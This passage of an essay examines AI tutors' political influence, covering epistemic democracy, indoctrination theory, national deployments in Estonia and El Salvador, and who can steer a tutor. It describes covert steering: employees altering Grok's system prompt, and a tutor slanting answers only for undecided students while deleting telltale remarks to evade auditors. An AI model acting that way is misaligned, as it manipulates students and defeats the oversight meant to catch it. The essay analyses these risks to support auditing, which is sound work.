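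In *Democratic Reason* (2013), the political theorist Hélène Landemore uses both kinds of result to defend democracy. She argues that inclusive discussion finds good options and majority rule then picks the best of them. She prefers many participants to a few experts partly because a larger group will probably contain more ways of thinking. This argument for larger groups would be weaker if one tutor had taught everyone, because a parliament of 500 people who share a blind spot is no better at seeing past it than a parliament of 50.

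### Noticing a mistake after the vote

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks both theorems leave out much of what makes democracies intelligent. In *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006), she prefers John Dewey's view of democracy as experiment. Citizens try a policy, see how it affects them, complain, and change it. On this view, elections matter partly because they recur, and protest and a free press matter because they reveal problems between elections. Anderson's example is community forestry in South Asia, where groups that shut women out of decisions lost what the women knew about the forests.

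On this view, the main danger of a shared error is that nobody notices it. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of spotting that a new tax is not working as promised. If 30 people look independently, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%, and among 1,000 people it is almost 100%. One person who notices can tell the others, so a democracy can recover from an error that fooled nearly everyone. This should make us less worried about a tutor's ordinary mistakes than we would be under Condorcet's model.

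But recovery depends on people checking the policy against something other than the source of the mistake. If they ask the tutor whether the tax is working, and it relies on the same faulty account of taxes, the thousand checks amount to only one. A farmer who has to sell land to pay the tax can tell that something is wrong without asking a tutor. Problems that people experience directly are therefore easier to correct than those they learn about from statistics, such as a slow fall in investment.

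Disagreement is a useful signal because some of it is normal even in a group that is almost certainly right. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two advisers dissent about 61% of the time. If nobody in a class ever disagrees with the tutor, the tutor may be excellent, or the students may have stopped checking what it says.

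### Questions without a correct answer

All the calculations about reliability depend on one option being correct, but many critics of epistemic democracy deny that political questions have correct answers. When a parliament votes on whether to spend more on hospitals or schools, it would be odd to say that the losing side got the answer wrong.

Defenders have several replies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the theorems don't require moral facts that hold everywhere and always. A standard a society has already settled on is enough, as long as it doesn't depend on the vote. Hawthorne argues that at least some votes are about which policy would best promote the public good. These replies won't satisfy someone who thinks the voters disagree about what the public good is.

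Shared factual errors matter whether or not any policy is objectively right, because people need facts to act on their own values. Suppose 60% of voters would favour a tax if they understood it, and each voter has an 80% chance of correctly working out which side fits their values. Then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% vote for the tax, and it passes. If a widely used tutor wrongly teaches that the tax applies to every family home, and 7 in every 100 voters switch from yes to no as a result, the tax fails by 49 to 51, even though most voters would have favoured it if they had understood it.

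The worry about unequal power also remains, and it doesn't depend on anyone being wrong. If 30% of voters vote as one source suggests, the other 70% must oppose it by more than 71 to 29 to defeat it. Even if only 5% follow the source, the rest need almost 53% against it. Someone who controlled that source would have far more influence than a citizen with one vote, which would be troubling even on a pure question of values. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues warn in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* that even weak biases in widely used models could significantly change the distribution of political beliefs, though the effects measured so far are mostly small or fade quickly.

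The objection does defeat one version of the worry. Suppose a tutor explains the facts accurately, and after a year more of its students think fairness matters more than investment. If there is no correct balance between the two, the students have not made an error, and neither Condorcet's theorem nor Page's identity gives a reason to regret that they agree. A parent could still object, but only to how the tutor changed the students' minds.

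## When does teaching about politics become indoctrination?

A parent who objects to how a tutor changed a student's mind will probably call it indoctrination. According to *The Great Indoctrination Re-construction Project* (Lang, 2007), the word was still a synonym for education in the early twentieth century, and in 1909 Ellwood Cubberley could openly propose to "implant" Anglo-Saxon ideas of law and order in immigrants' children. The philosopher John Dewey and other reformers objected to implanting ideas in children at all, and "indoctrination" became their name for it. But Dewey also wanted schools to produce democratic citizens. He argued that nobody can stamp reflection and judgment into a child, so a democracy, which depends on them, can't sustain itself by indoctrination as a dictatorship can.

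### What may a school teach about politics?

John Stuart Mill was most afraid of uniformity. In the last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that the state should require every child to be educated and help poor families with the fees, but leave most of the teaching to others. He called a general state education "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another", in whatever mould pleased those in power. He thought any state schools should be one experiment among many competing ones. The state could check the results with public exams. On politics and religion, these would test whether students knew who held an opinion and on what grounds, so an atheist could pass one on the evidence for Christianity without professing to believe it. Mill was writing about governments, but his argument applies equally to a company whose tutor teaches most of a country's children.

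The political theorist Amy Gutmann thinks competition between schools is not enough, because if parents have sole control of schooling, a country may contain many ways of life while its children learn only about their own family's (quoted by Hauptli, 2026, in *Gutmann On How Our Democratic Society Should Make Decisions About Education*). In *Democracy & democratic education*, Gutmann (1993) proposes a limit on the teaching itself, a principle of nonrepression that forbids the state, and any group within it, from using education to restrict rational deliberation about different ways of life. The principle does not require neutrality, since Gutmann thinks schools must teach the virtues people need to deliberate together, such as truthfulness, toleration and mutual respect. But she thinks students should also learn to think critically about those virtues.

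In *Creating Citizens*, Callan likewise holds that a liberal democracy must teach allegiance to its values for them to survive, even though this limits how far schools can accommodate families who reject them. Under both theories, a tutor could argue for toleration but could not stop a student from arguing against it.

The philosopher Michael Hand proposes an epistemic criterion for deciding which questions a teacher may present as settled. As Tillson (2017) summarizes it in *When to Teach for Belief*, teachers should teach a claim as true if it is known to be true, and correct students who believe something known to be false. If a claim is merely plausible, they should explain it without trying to persuade anyone. Hand argues that staying neutral on a settled question suggests to students that evidence doesn't matter, and that a teacher who persuades them of an unsettled claim must have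 used something other than evidence.

Tillson finds both arguments faulty. Students may assume that a silent teacher wants them to work out the answer, and evidence can make a belief reasonable without making disagreement unreasonable. He still defends the criterion where a mistake would be harmful, as with the claim that smoking causes cancer. *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* (2020) raises another difficulty, which is that teachers can mistake a disputed standard for a settled one. An AI tutor could repeat that mistake in every school that uses it.

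Dewey's followers care more about who students learn with. Education Next's *Experiencing Democracy in the Classroom* argues that knowledge alone does not make a citizen, and that students must repeatedly practise deliberating, changing their minds and working with people who see the world differently. A tutor can play a political opponent, and students who practised with an AI became more open to sharing their views. But a simulated opponent is not affected by the decisions it reaches with a student.

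### Four tests and three tutors

Philosophers have mostly identified indoctrination by the teacher's intention, the teaching method, the content or the outcome. Ivan Snook, whom Lang quotes, used intention and held that teachers indoctrinate when they mean pupils to believe something regardless of the evidence. *Indoctrination* (Ranalli, 2022) describes the other three tests. Teaching is indoctrination under the method test if it gets students to believe something without enabling them to evaluate it rationally, under the content test if it teaches an ideology, and under the outcome test if it makes students dogmatic, so that they dismiss relevant challenges to their beliefs.

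Imagine three tutors. The first teaches that officials counted the votes fairly in the last election, and it describes the recounts and court rulings, which all support this. But its provider is worried about false rumours and has told it to hold that position whatever evidence a student produces. The second has a default slant and teaches that the minimum wage should rise, though it gives reasons and answers objections fairly. The third also has a default slant but only asks questions. It asks how a family on the minimum wage pays the rent and how much profit large employers make, but never what a small café would do if wages rose.

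| Test | Says the count was fair | Says the minimum wage should rise | Only asks questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Indoctrination | Not indoctrination | Not indoctrination |
| Method | Partly, because it gives evidence but won't reconsider | Not indoctrination | Unclear |
| Content | Not indoctrination | Indoctrination, if the view is part of an ideology | Not indoctrination, because it asserts nothing |
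| Outcome | Depends on the students | Depends on the students | Depends on the students |

By the intention test, the only tutor that indoctrinates is the one teaching a well-established fact. This makes some sense because, although its students' belief is true, the tutor would have told them the same thing if the count had been fraudulent. Thomas Green, another philosopher Lang discusses, argued that teachers can indoctrinate students with the truth, which is a problem because the students won't know it is the truth.

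The content test gives the opposite result for the election and the minimum wage. But Ranalli points out that teaching students why democracy is just also promotes an ideology, so ordinary civic education would fail the test too. Restricting the test to false or unjustified ideologies doesn't help much, because people disagree about which those are. Hand's criterion does better here. Whether the minimum wage should rise depends partly on disputed evidence and partly on values, so a tutor shouldn't teach the question as settled. Warnick and Smith would be more lenient, because they defend "soft-directive" teaching, in which teachers say what they think, give their reasons and invite students to consider why they might be wrong. Tillson replies that this approach could leave students as sure of how the dinosaurs died as they are that dinosaurs existed.

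Nobody can apply the outcome test just by reading a tutor's answers. The persuasion experiments suggest that a single slanted lesson rarely produces dogmatism, since the effect of the slanted conversation about social media had almost disappeared after nine weeks. Ranalli also suggests that dogmatic belief in something true, such as that the Earth is round, may be harmless. That doesn't apply to elections, because each count is separate and the next could be dishonest, in which case a student who had learned to dismiss every report of fraud would be wrong.

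The questioning tutor is the hardest to judge, partly because asking questions is usually good teaching. Hand calls it "steering" when a teacher uses questions to lead a class to a conclusion chosen in advance. Tillson compares this to school science, where a teacher tells students who get the wrong result that they did the experiment wrong. That is reasonable when the answer is known, but harder to justify on a question like the minimum wage, which economists still debate.

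Hand (2013), in *Framing Classroom Discussion of Same‐Sex Marriage*, distinguishes steering a discussion from framing it, which means deciding what it is about. A tutor that asks only about rent and profits frames the minimum wage as a matter between poor families and rich companies. The student does all the reasoning, and may do it well, but can't weigh the problems a higher wage might cause a café if they never come up. Gregory, in *The Procedurally Directive Approach to Teaching Controversial Issues*, recommends that teachers guide the inquiry instead of persuading, and turn competing frames into open questions. For example, a tutor could ask who else a higher minimum wage might affect.

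### Slant that nobody intended

Under the intention test, the second and third tutors aren't indoctrinating students, but only because nobody chose their slant. If an official had written the same slant into the system prompt so that students would believe it regardless of the evidence, the same words would count as indoctrination. Tillson raises this problem for human teachers, doubting that if two teachers behave identically, one can be right and the other wrong just because their intentions differ. He also notes that teachers can promote a view without meaning to, by nodding at one student's comment and raising an eyebrow at another's. A tutor does something similar if it calls one side's argument a great point and asks the other side for evidence.

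Other philosophers have moved away from the teacher's intention altogether. In *Another Look At Indoctrination*, Casement (1983) argues that the debate had neglected the learner's experience. *Indoctrination and Social Context* (2017) looks at the whole system in which people with authority help to make students closed-minded. This systemic view suits an AI tutor better, since the provider, the firm that builds the tutor and the school may each contribute to closed-mindedness without any of them wanting it.

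Negligence is a more useful idea than intention here. Tillson counts risking harm as a wrong, whether it is done knowingly or carelessly. A provider that never checks its model for slant is careless, and one that reads the published tests and does nothing is taking the risk knowingly. Intention still helps predict what happens next, because someone who chose one slant can choose another.

The philosopher Sonia Maria Pavel doubts that any neutral test for indoctrination can work. In *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026), she describes a teacher in Idaho who was told to take down a sign reading "Everyone is welcome here", with drawings of hands in different skin tones, because of the wider dispute over diversity programmes. Bare walls would also have shaped the children. Pavel argues that critical thinking grows out of things children never chose, such as their language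 and family habits, so a test strict enough to rule out every nonrational influence would rule out schooling. In her view, people accuse each other of indoctrination to avoid arguing about what schools should teach.

She is probably right that we can't use the tests to decide what belongs in a syllabus. But they can help us identify narrower faults, such as a tutor that refuses to reconsider, which people with very different politics could object to. Even that agreement has limits. Lang argues that the modern idea of indoctrination was built to protect the liberal ideal of the independent individual, and a parent who values obedience to a religious tradition above independence may not share that idea.

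### Reasons a student can inspect

Manipulation, like persuasion, can use reasons. Callan and Arena, quoted by Ranalli, observe that the most flagrant indoctrinators often teach arguments, including standard rebuttals to heresies. Besides hearing a tutor's reasons, a student needs to be able to find out how the tutor chose them. The five genuine cases that misled the student who was wondering about the minimum wage would not have persuaded her if the tutor had admitted that it picked them to match her view. A tutor that openly presents one side and offers to present the other is only slightly less persuasive for saying so.

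A rough test for manipulation is therefore whether the tutor could explain its method without weakening the effect. But the test can miss some cases. Warning people about the biased autocomplete assistant did not reduce its effect on their opinions, so an influence can survive disclosure just because people don't know how to correct for it. Students need both an honest description of the tutor and something to compare it with.

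Students can't check everything for themselves. Tillson points out that a person can reasonably believe Everest is higher than K2 because they read it in a reliable encyclopaedia. He thinks that giving students the arguments on specialist questions and telling them to choose would mislead them about their competence. A tutor that reports what experts agree on isn't manipulating students, as long as it makes clear that they are relying on the experts' word.

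Another question is whether a student should rely on the tutor. Tanchuk and Taylor (2025), in *Personalized Learning with AI Tutors*, propose judging people, tools and institutions by their motivation, inclusivity, accountability, accuracy and "reciprocal epistemic transparency". For a civics tutor, this could mean asking whether the provider profits from students learning or only from their continued use, whose views the tutor includes, who answers for its mistakes and how often it is right. The tutor and the student would have to be transparent to each other, but a tutor with memory may store a lot of information about a student who has never seen its system prompt.

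A sixteen-year-old can't answer most of these questions alone. Even adults in the persuasion experiments barely noticed when a larger share of what they heard was false. Tanchuk and Taylor therefore treat trust as a shared responsibility that includes a duty to improve the conditions in which people learn. That responsibility can't be shared equally, because while a student can report a suspicious answer and a teacher can check it against other sources, the provider is in the best position to look for a pattern across thousands of conversations.

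### A lesson that nobody else hears

Bias is easier to detect in a textbook than in an AI tutor because anyone can read the textbook. A parent who finds a slanted page knows that every student has the same page, but a tutor's fair answer to one student reveals little about what it told another.

In other respects the tutor is better. A student who doubts what it says can ask it for the other side, which isn't possible with a textbook. Chats can also leave a written record, unlike most classroom remarks, so their privacy depends partly on who may read it. If parents could read it, they might discover a slant, but they would also see what their children had been wondering about. A student from a devout family might then never ask about other religions, or about having none. Gutmann's principle gives a reason to worry about this, since it forbids parents as well as governments to close off other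 ways of life.

Classmates provide a check that a parent reading transcripts can't. Gutmann cites a lesson at a Brooklyn high school about whether the United States was right to drop the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The teacher asked rapid questions instead of lecturing, and the students argued heatedly and mostly tried out several points of view. The teacher chose the questions, much as the third tutor does, but if the teacher had forgotten to ask about Japanese civilians, any student could have mentioned them to the whole class. When a student thinks of the café in a private chat, her classmates don't hear it. A slanted tutor therefore seems worse than an equally slanted textbook if students use it alone, but it could be better if the class later compares what the tutor told each of them.

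### The objections from right and left

*Parental Rights in the Age of AI Education*, an essay in the conservative Claremont Institute's publication The American Mind, broadly supports AI tutors, partly because they make homeschooling easier. It warns that the left, which it says already controls educational institutions, could control the tutors too. It argues that most models lean left because writing on the internet does, and that laws requiring "culturally responsive" or "equity" standards would push them further left. A tutor could then, it argues, shape a child's values through word choice, emphasis and omission, without overt indoctrination. The essay holds that parents have a right to know what values a tutor conveys, to choose one that reflects their own, and to obtain their child's chats or delete the child's data from the tutor's memory.

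A Truthout essay warns of corporations and a right-wing government working together. It cites a Human Rights Watch report on Meta's suppression of pro-Palestinian posts, PEN America's count of about 16,000 book bans in public schools since 2021, and state laws against teaching critical race theory. It predicts that companies that already censor will censor tutors when a government tells them to. It also predicts that underfunded schools will save money by cutting teaching hours, which would remove the people most able to resist.

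Both essays argue that a government could control a few models more easily than thousands of teachers, but each treats the other side's idea of fairness as censorship. The American Mind essay argues that equity standards would force models to distort the truth, while the Truthout essay describes the Trump administration's demand for "objective" models as a way to suppress discussion of social justice. A rule that only required tutors to be unbiased would not settle this dispute.

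Their remedies have different weaknesses. The American Mind calls for letting families choose among tutors with different values, which is close to Mill's competing experiments. Gutmann's objection to parental control applies here, because each child might hear only the family's own views even if the country had a variety of tutors. Rival tutors might also differ less than they appear to if they run on similar models. Truthout argues for leaving education to human teachers, but that offers little to a student who is stuck on an essay in the evening and has nobody to ask.

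### But human teachers are biased too

The American Mind concedes that today's models may be less ideological than many teachers. A common reply is that teachers' biases vary, whereas one model's biases repeat. Some invented numbers show how much this helps. Suppose a student has 16 teachers who discuss politics, and that teachers' leans have a standard deviation of 10 points around whatever lean the profession shares. Then

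*typical lean of a student's teachers = shared lean ± 10 ÷ √16 = shared lean ± 2.5*

If teachers have no shared lean, their differences mostly cancel out, and about two thirds of students have teachers whose average lean is within 2.5 points of neutral. But if teachers share a lean of 5 points to the left, having more teachers won't cancel it, and a tutor that leans 5 points to the left would be no more biased than the average teacher.

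Variety would still make a difference. If the teachers' leans follow a normal distribution, about 31% would lean right despite the shared lean to the left, so a student with 16 teachers would typically have about five who lean right. That student would learn from experience that educated adults disagree, and would hear some of them argue the other side sincerely. A student who took all 16 courses with the same tutor would get answers that varied with the wording of the questions, but around the same lean. If the tutor worked alongside the teachers instead of replacing them, the student would still have the five right-leaning teachers.

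## Who decides what AI tutors say, and could they steer it?

A one-line edit to an AI tutor's system prompt can be enough to steer the tutor. The danger depends on who can make that edit and what would happen to them if they did.

### The companies behind the tutors

In May, OpenAI (2026) reported that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week, and by September it put the figure at 1.2 billion. Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable, because a monthly count includes people who open an app only once in a month, and neither figure counts students separately.

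Many AI tutors with different names run on the same few models. Khan Academy launched Khanmigo on OpenAI's GPT-4, and Microsoft built its Copilot assistant mainly on OpenAI's models before adding some of Anthropic's in 2025. A school that replaced ChatGPT with Copilot might therefore get a new brand and some different settings but still use OpenAI's models. Google offers Gemini to schools along with its classroom software, and Anthropic sells universities a version of Claude. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nobody knows how many tutors use these models, because people who download one don't have to tell its developer what they do with it.

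National contracts can put a whole school system on one provider's model. OpenAI launched its Education for Countries programme in January 2026, and by May its members included Estonia, Greece, Slovakia, Kazakhstan, Jordan, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. OpenAI says more than a million students in Jordan have "engaged" with a teaching assistant called Siraj, though that presumably could include students who asked it only one question. Singapore's education ministry has been trying tools from several suppliers, which should make it easier to drop one of them.

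### Estonia shares control with OpenAI

According to Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025), a notice from the European Union's education information network, the Estonian education ministry leads the national programme, AI Leap, and opened talks with OpenAI and Anthropic. The resulting student app runs on ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for schools. Thian, in *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, reports that the ministry, university researchers and OpenAI adapted the app together, and that the foundation in charge of AI Leap keeps refining its system instructions. OpenAI therefore controls the model, while Estonians help shape the instructions it is given.

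Apolitical's *AI Leap* describes how the foundation continuously tests the app against 19 criteria from Estonian educational psychologists, such as whether it helps students plan and prompts them to catch their own mistakes. If a student asks for an essay on Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. These examples all concern teaching methods. A tutor could do all of this and still steer students, for instance by asking only about rent and profits in a lesson on the minimum wage.

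The pilot covers all 154 upper secondary schools in the country, with about 20,000 students. OpenAI says ChatGPT Edu "reaches" more than 20,000, but use is much lower. By March 2026, about two months after the app opened to all students, 7,700 had activated accounts. Just under half of those, or fewer than one in five of all students, used the app each week. In May the education minister said about half of the students were using it, according to Fintech Baltic. The government planned to add 38,000 more students in 2026, many in vocational schools.

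The foundation also commissioned an independent risk assessment from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics. AI Leap's summary lists twelve risks, including "value drift", in which an app controlled by an outside company conveys values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. That definition treats the state's values as the standard. This is reasonable for a democracy worried about a foreign supplier, but it wouldn't protect students from a future Estonian government that wanted to steer them itself.

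Schools may also have too little control over the app to meet their legal duties. Euronews (2026) reports that principals are responsible for carrying out the programme and for its results, so a principal could have to answer for a tutor whose model and main instructions the school can't change. Estonia could reduce its dependence by building its own app, but the assessment warns that a domestic one might be less secure and of lower quality. Staying with a foreign supplier also has risks, including a price rise or service failure.

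### El Salvador's agreement with xAI

In December 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI (2025), announced that under an agreement with El Salvador's government it would bring its model, Grok, to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million students within two years. President Nayib Bukele called the country a "testbed". The company and the government are to develop the system together, along with new datasets and methods that other countries could use. xAI does not say in the announcement who will write the system prompt, who may read students' chats, or whether the government can refuse an update to the model.

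The tutors had reached far fewer schools by the following September. Minero's *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel* (2026) reports that Bukele said that month that a pilot had run in 171 public schools for just over a year, and that the programme had since expanded to more than 1,000 and would reach the rest within 18 months. Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026) puts the reform's target at about 500,000 students, roughly half of xAI's figure.

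It is also hard to tell how much of the tutoring Grok does. El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026) names two other companies, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs, that are helping develop the tools. The reform began with ten schools in 2024, and the 171-school pilot seems to have started before the agreement with xAI. Bukele compared the pilot students' test scores with the averages for Germany and Sweden, but Grok may have contributed little to the students' scores. He has said that people shouldn't attribute them to AI tutors alone.

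The reform's funders also have some influence over it. The World Bank (2026) is lending El Salvador $501 million, and will release the money as the country makes progress in learning, uses technology effectively and strengthens its institutions. Those conditions give the government a reason to care whether a tutor teaches reading and maths well, but not whether it teaches history fairly. *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas* (Martínez, 2026) reports that Jen Kha, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in xAI, said El Salvador had put Grok into schools for free. If so, the government can't threaten to withhold payment when it dislikes an update.

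A government that wanted to misuse its tutor would also be harder to stop in El Salvador than in Estonia. Bukele's party dominates the legislature, which abolished presidential term limits in 2025. If he and xAI agreed on how Grok should describe his presidency, few institutions in El Salvador could overrule them. There is no evidence of such an agreement.

### Five places to make a change

| What someone could change | Who can change it | How long it takes | Who might notice |
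|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | The provider, and anyone who publishes enough text online | Months | Almost nobody, since most providers keep the text secret |
| Post-training | The provider, or whoever retrains an open-weight model | Days to months | Testers who kept the old model's answers |
| System prompt | The provider, and the firm, ministry or foundation that builds the tutor | Minutes | Users who get the model to print it or who see odd answers |
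| Sources the tutor searches | Whoever runs the search or picks the course material | Minutes | Readers who check the citations, though they can't see what is missing |
| School settings | The school or the teacher | Minutes | Other teachers at the school |

The best-known case of a changed system prompt is from May 2025. Velez and colleagues recount that Grok answered questions about baseball and sinus treatments with claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said somebody had altered the system prompt without authorization early on 14 May, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, require a review before any employee could change them, and have staff monitor its answers around the clock.

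xAI did not name the person. If its account is right, one employee had been able to change what a product with millions of users said about politics, which is worrying even if the company never wanted it. But users caught the change within a day because it was so clumsy. If the instruction had applied only to questions about Africa, it could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Three months earlier, users who looked at Grok's instructions had found that they directed it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee for that change too, and the company reversed it. Readers could hardly have spotted the change from Grok's answers, since each one could look well sourced without the missing articles.

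In July 2025, Musk openly intervened after Grok told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilization was misinformation and disinformation. He apologized for the "idiotic response" and promised a fix, and by the next day Grok's answer was low birth rates. In a *New York Times* comparison cited by Brookings, Grok's July version answered more than half of the political questions further to the right than its May version. Brookings thinks xAI probably did this through further training, though a new system prompt could also explain an overnight change. In the same month, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, and xAI apologized.

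Even with this much control, Musk did not get a consistently conservative chatbot. Grok moved right on one of Brookings's two political quizzes but still came out as an "establishment liberal" on the other. Gab's chatbot, Arya, came out as conservative, but its answers changed on 42.5% of the questions when Brookings asked them again. It also garbled some of the answer choices, writing "agreeStrongly" instead of "Strongly agree". An owner who tries to change a model's politics may get inconsistent results.

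Restricting a chatbot's sources can be even less effective. Truth Search, the chatbot on Trump's social network Truth Social, runs on Perplexity's search engine. It cited the same few conservative outlets whatever Brookings asked, even when their articles had little to do with the question. Its answers still came out left of centre on both quizzes, presumably because the underlying model already leaned that way. But a student who followed the links would have read only conservative articles.

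Schools have the least power to change a tutor, and they often don't use what they have. Hardly any instructors in the Maryland trial kept the guided mode on, for example. So whoever chooses the default settings will in practice choose the settings most schools use.

### What governments require

China regulates the answers directly. Its 2023 rules for generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. A technical standard published the next year calls for companies to test their models with at least 2,000 questions. A model must decline at least 95% of a list of forbidden questions. It must also decline no more than 5% of a second list, which includes questions about China's political system, so a company can't comply just by making its model refuse to discuss politics.

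In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. The US government wants American models to win, so the centre's choice of narratives deserves some scepticism. But the result fits Buyl and colleagues' finding that Chinese models writing in Chinese favoured Chinese leaders. Some of the censorship happens in DeepSeek's own app, which has deleted answers while users were reading them. People who download the model avoid that filter, but they still get whatever the company trained into the model.

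A government can also influence models it doesn't regulate. Hannah Waight, Margaret Roberts and colleagues found large amounts of Chinese state propaganda in open collections of Chinese-language training text. Commercial models had memorized distinctive phrases from the propaganda, which suggests that they were trained on it too. When the researchers trained an open-weight model on some of it, the model became more favourable towards China's leaders and institutions. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers about those leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. A student in Toronto who uses Chinese to ask an American AI tutor about Chinese history could therefore get a more favourable account of the Communist Party than a classmate who asks in English, although nobody at the provider chose this.

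State media are well suited to this kind of influence because they publish a lot and rarely charge for it. When newspapers put their articles behind a paywall or forbid AI companies to use them, state media may make up a larger share of the training text.

The United States government has used its power as a customer. President Trump's order against "woke AI", signed in July 2025, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Guidance issued in December 2025 covers how agencies should write these requirements into their contracts. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user", as quoted in Free Systems' *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*.

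There is a reasonable case for such a rule. Taxpayers of every party pay for these models, and a government shouldn't buy one that secretly favors one side. Providers' own adjustments have also distorted facts. Google's Gemini, for example, generated historically inaccurate pictures of Nazis and America's founders, possibly because the company had overcorrected for racial bias. Under the order, companies can still sell other models to private customers, and suppliers can meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing their system prompts and test results.

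The objection is that the order is itself politically one-sided. It includes systemic racism in its list of ideological ideas and has no matching list of conservative ones. A provider might therefore put its contract at risk if its model explained the research on systemic racism, and it could make the model avoid the listed subjects. The order directly covers only the few schools that the federal government runs, such as those for military families, but a provider that doesn't want to maintain two models might sell the cautious one to every school.

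The ban on hidden partisan judgments could survive a change of government without much argument, since it would protect conservatives under a Democratic president as well, but the list of suspect ideas probably couldn't. There is little sign so far that either has changed the main models. Brookings found that Grok was the only mainstream chatbot that had moved noticeably to the right, but it ran its tests before the December guidance.

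The exception for the "end user" would be hard to apply in a classroom. If an official wrote a slant into a tutor's system prompt, the student would not have asked for it and usually couldn't read it, so the exception shouldn't apply. But a supplier might argue that the school is the end user. Free Systems argues that the exception could also encourage models that infer a person's politics from past chats and tailor their answers to match without saying so. Its author, who discloses consulting income from Meta and from Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency business, would rather have people choose a perspective openly.

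### Does downloading a model take back control?

A ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep the same version for years, so the developer can't suddenly change a civics lesson. The ministry also writes the system prompt and can retrain the model. Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 in February 2025, after experts had identified about 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors. But if R1 also had a slant on a subject that wasn't on the list, such as Korean history, the retraining could easily have left it in place.

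Downloading a model limits what its developer can do later, but the developer's earlier choices remain in the model. If a thousand schools download the same model, those choices reach all of them.

Whoever runs a copy of an open-weight model controls later changes to it. If that is a national ministry, the country has exchanged a foreign company's power for its own government's. This would probably be a good exchange in Estonia, where courts, opposition parties and newspapers can challenge the ministry, but a bad one in a country where the government is the most likely to steer what tutors say. Open-weight models spread control only if many schools or firms pick different ones and know how to adapt them. Most schools don't have anyone who can retrain a model, so they would probably buy a ready-made tutor from a firm, which would then control it.

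### Who would want to steer, and what might stop them?

A provider has a direct interest in how the public thinks about AI, but no obvious interest in changing students' views on abortion. Velez and colleagues chose basic income for their experiment partly for this reason. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chairs a non-profit that has studied basic income as a response to jobs lost to AI, and the researchers argue that companies are more likely to promote policies they have a stake in. In a civics course, the lessons to watch would be those on regulating technology, copyright, or breaking up large companies. A teacher checking for a left or right slant could miss a slant on these subjects, because opinion on them is divided within both parties.

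Governments have broader motives than providers. A ruling party might care how students understand a past war, a separatist region or the last election. It may also set the syllabus and the exam, so it can require students to study these topics, while a provider acting alone has to wait for someone to raise them.

Companies that steer their users also risk losing them. People who disliked Grok's remarks about South Africa could switch to another app, but students can't switch if their school requires a particular tutor for graded work.

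Estonian students have a little more freedom, because AI Leap lets them and their teachers decide how much to use the app, but they don't seem to like it much. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of a report by OpenAI, gives its average rating as 3.07 out of 5 among 182 students, and those who would discourage others from using it outnumbered those who would recommend it by 27.5 percentage points. They may just find its questions annoying. Between 64% and 90% of Estonian students were already using commercial tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork when the programme began, so many can go back to those. Students who switch to ordinary ChatGPT are no longer subject to the foundation's instructions, but they still rely on OpenAI.

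A country can leave a provider too, though leaving gets harder once it has trained its teachers and planned its lessons around one product. Estonia has given its teachers accounts with both ChatGPT and Gemini, so they have some practice with a second provider.

The other restraint is the fear of getting caught. Truthout cites the scholar Shoshana Zuboff's observation that last century's dictators needed henchmen, who needed henchmen of their own. Steering a tutor would take far fewer people. But a slanted system prompt produces similar answers for strangers all over the world, who can save and compare them, which is how people caught the slant in Grok's answers.

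Auditing a tutor by asking it questions works best when everyone gets the same answer. Suppose a tutor slants one in every 100 of its answers about taxes, at random. An auditor who asks it 100 questions about taxes has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and needs to ask about 300 to bring that down to 5%. This isn't too alarming, since 300 questions take little effort to ask and a slant this rare would affect few students.

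Slanted answers are harder to detect if a tutor gives them only to certain students, such as those whose stored chats suggest that they are undecided about a tax. An auditor with a new account has no stored chats, and could miss the slant no matter how many questions they asked. The provider could also delete remarks that might reveal the slant. Velez and colleagues had a second model check whether each of the chatbot's remarks about basic income sounded forced, and their system deleted any closing paragraph that did before the participant saw it. They did this to keep the experiment realistic, but a company could do the same to avoid suspicion.

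Privacy rules can make such a slant even harder to find. Estonian law now treats a student's chats with AI as private correspondence, so teachers can't read them without the student's explicit consent, according to Thian. Students tend to mix schoolwork with personal matters in these chats, so the law protects much more than their essays. But if the app told each student in a class something different about a tax, the teacher would find out only if enough of them agreed to share their chats.

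## What would reduce the risk, and at what cost?

Correcting a slanted tutor requires finding the slant first. Providers look for it by asking their own models large numbers of political questions. This is cheap, but the result depends on which questions they choose and how they mark the answers.

### The companies' own tests

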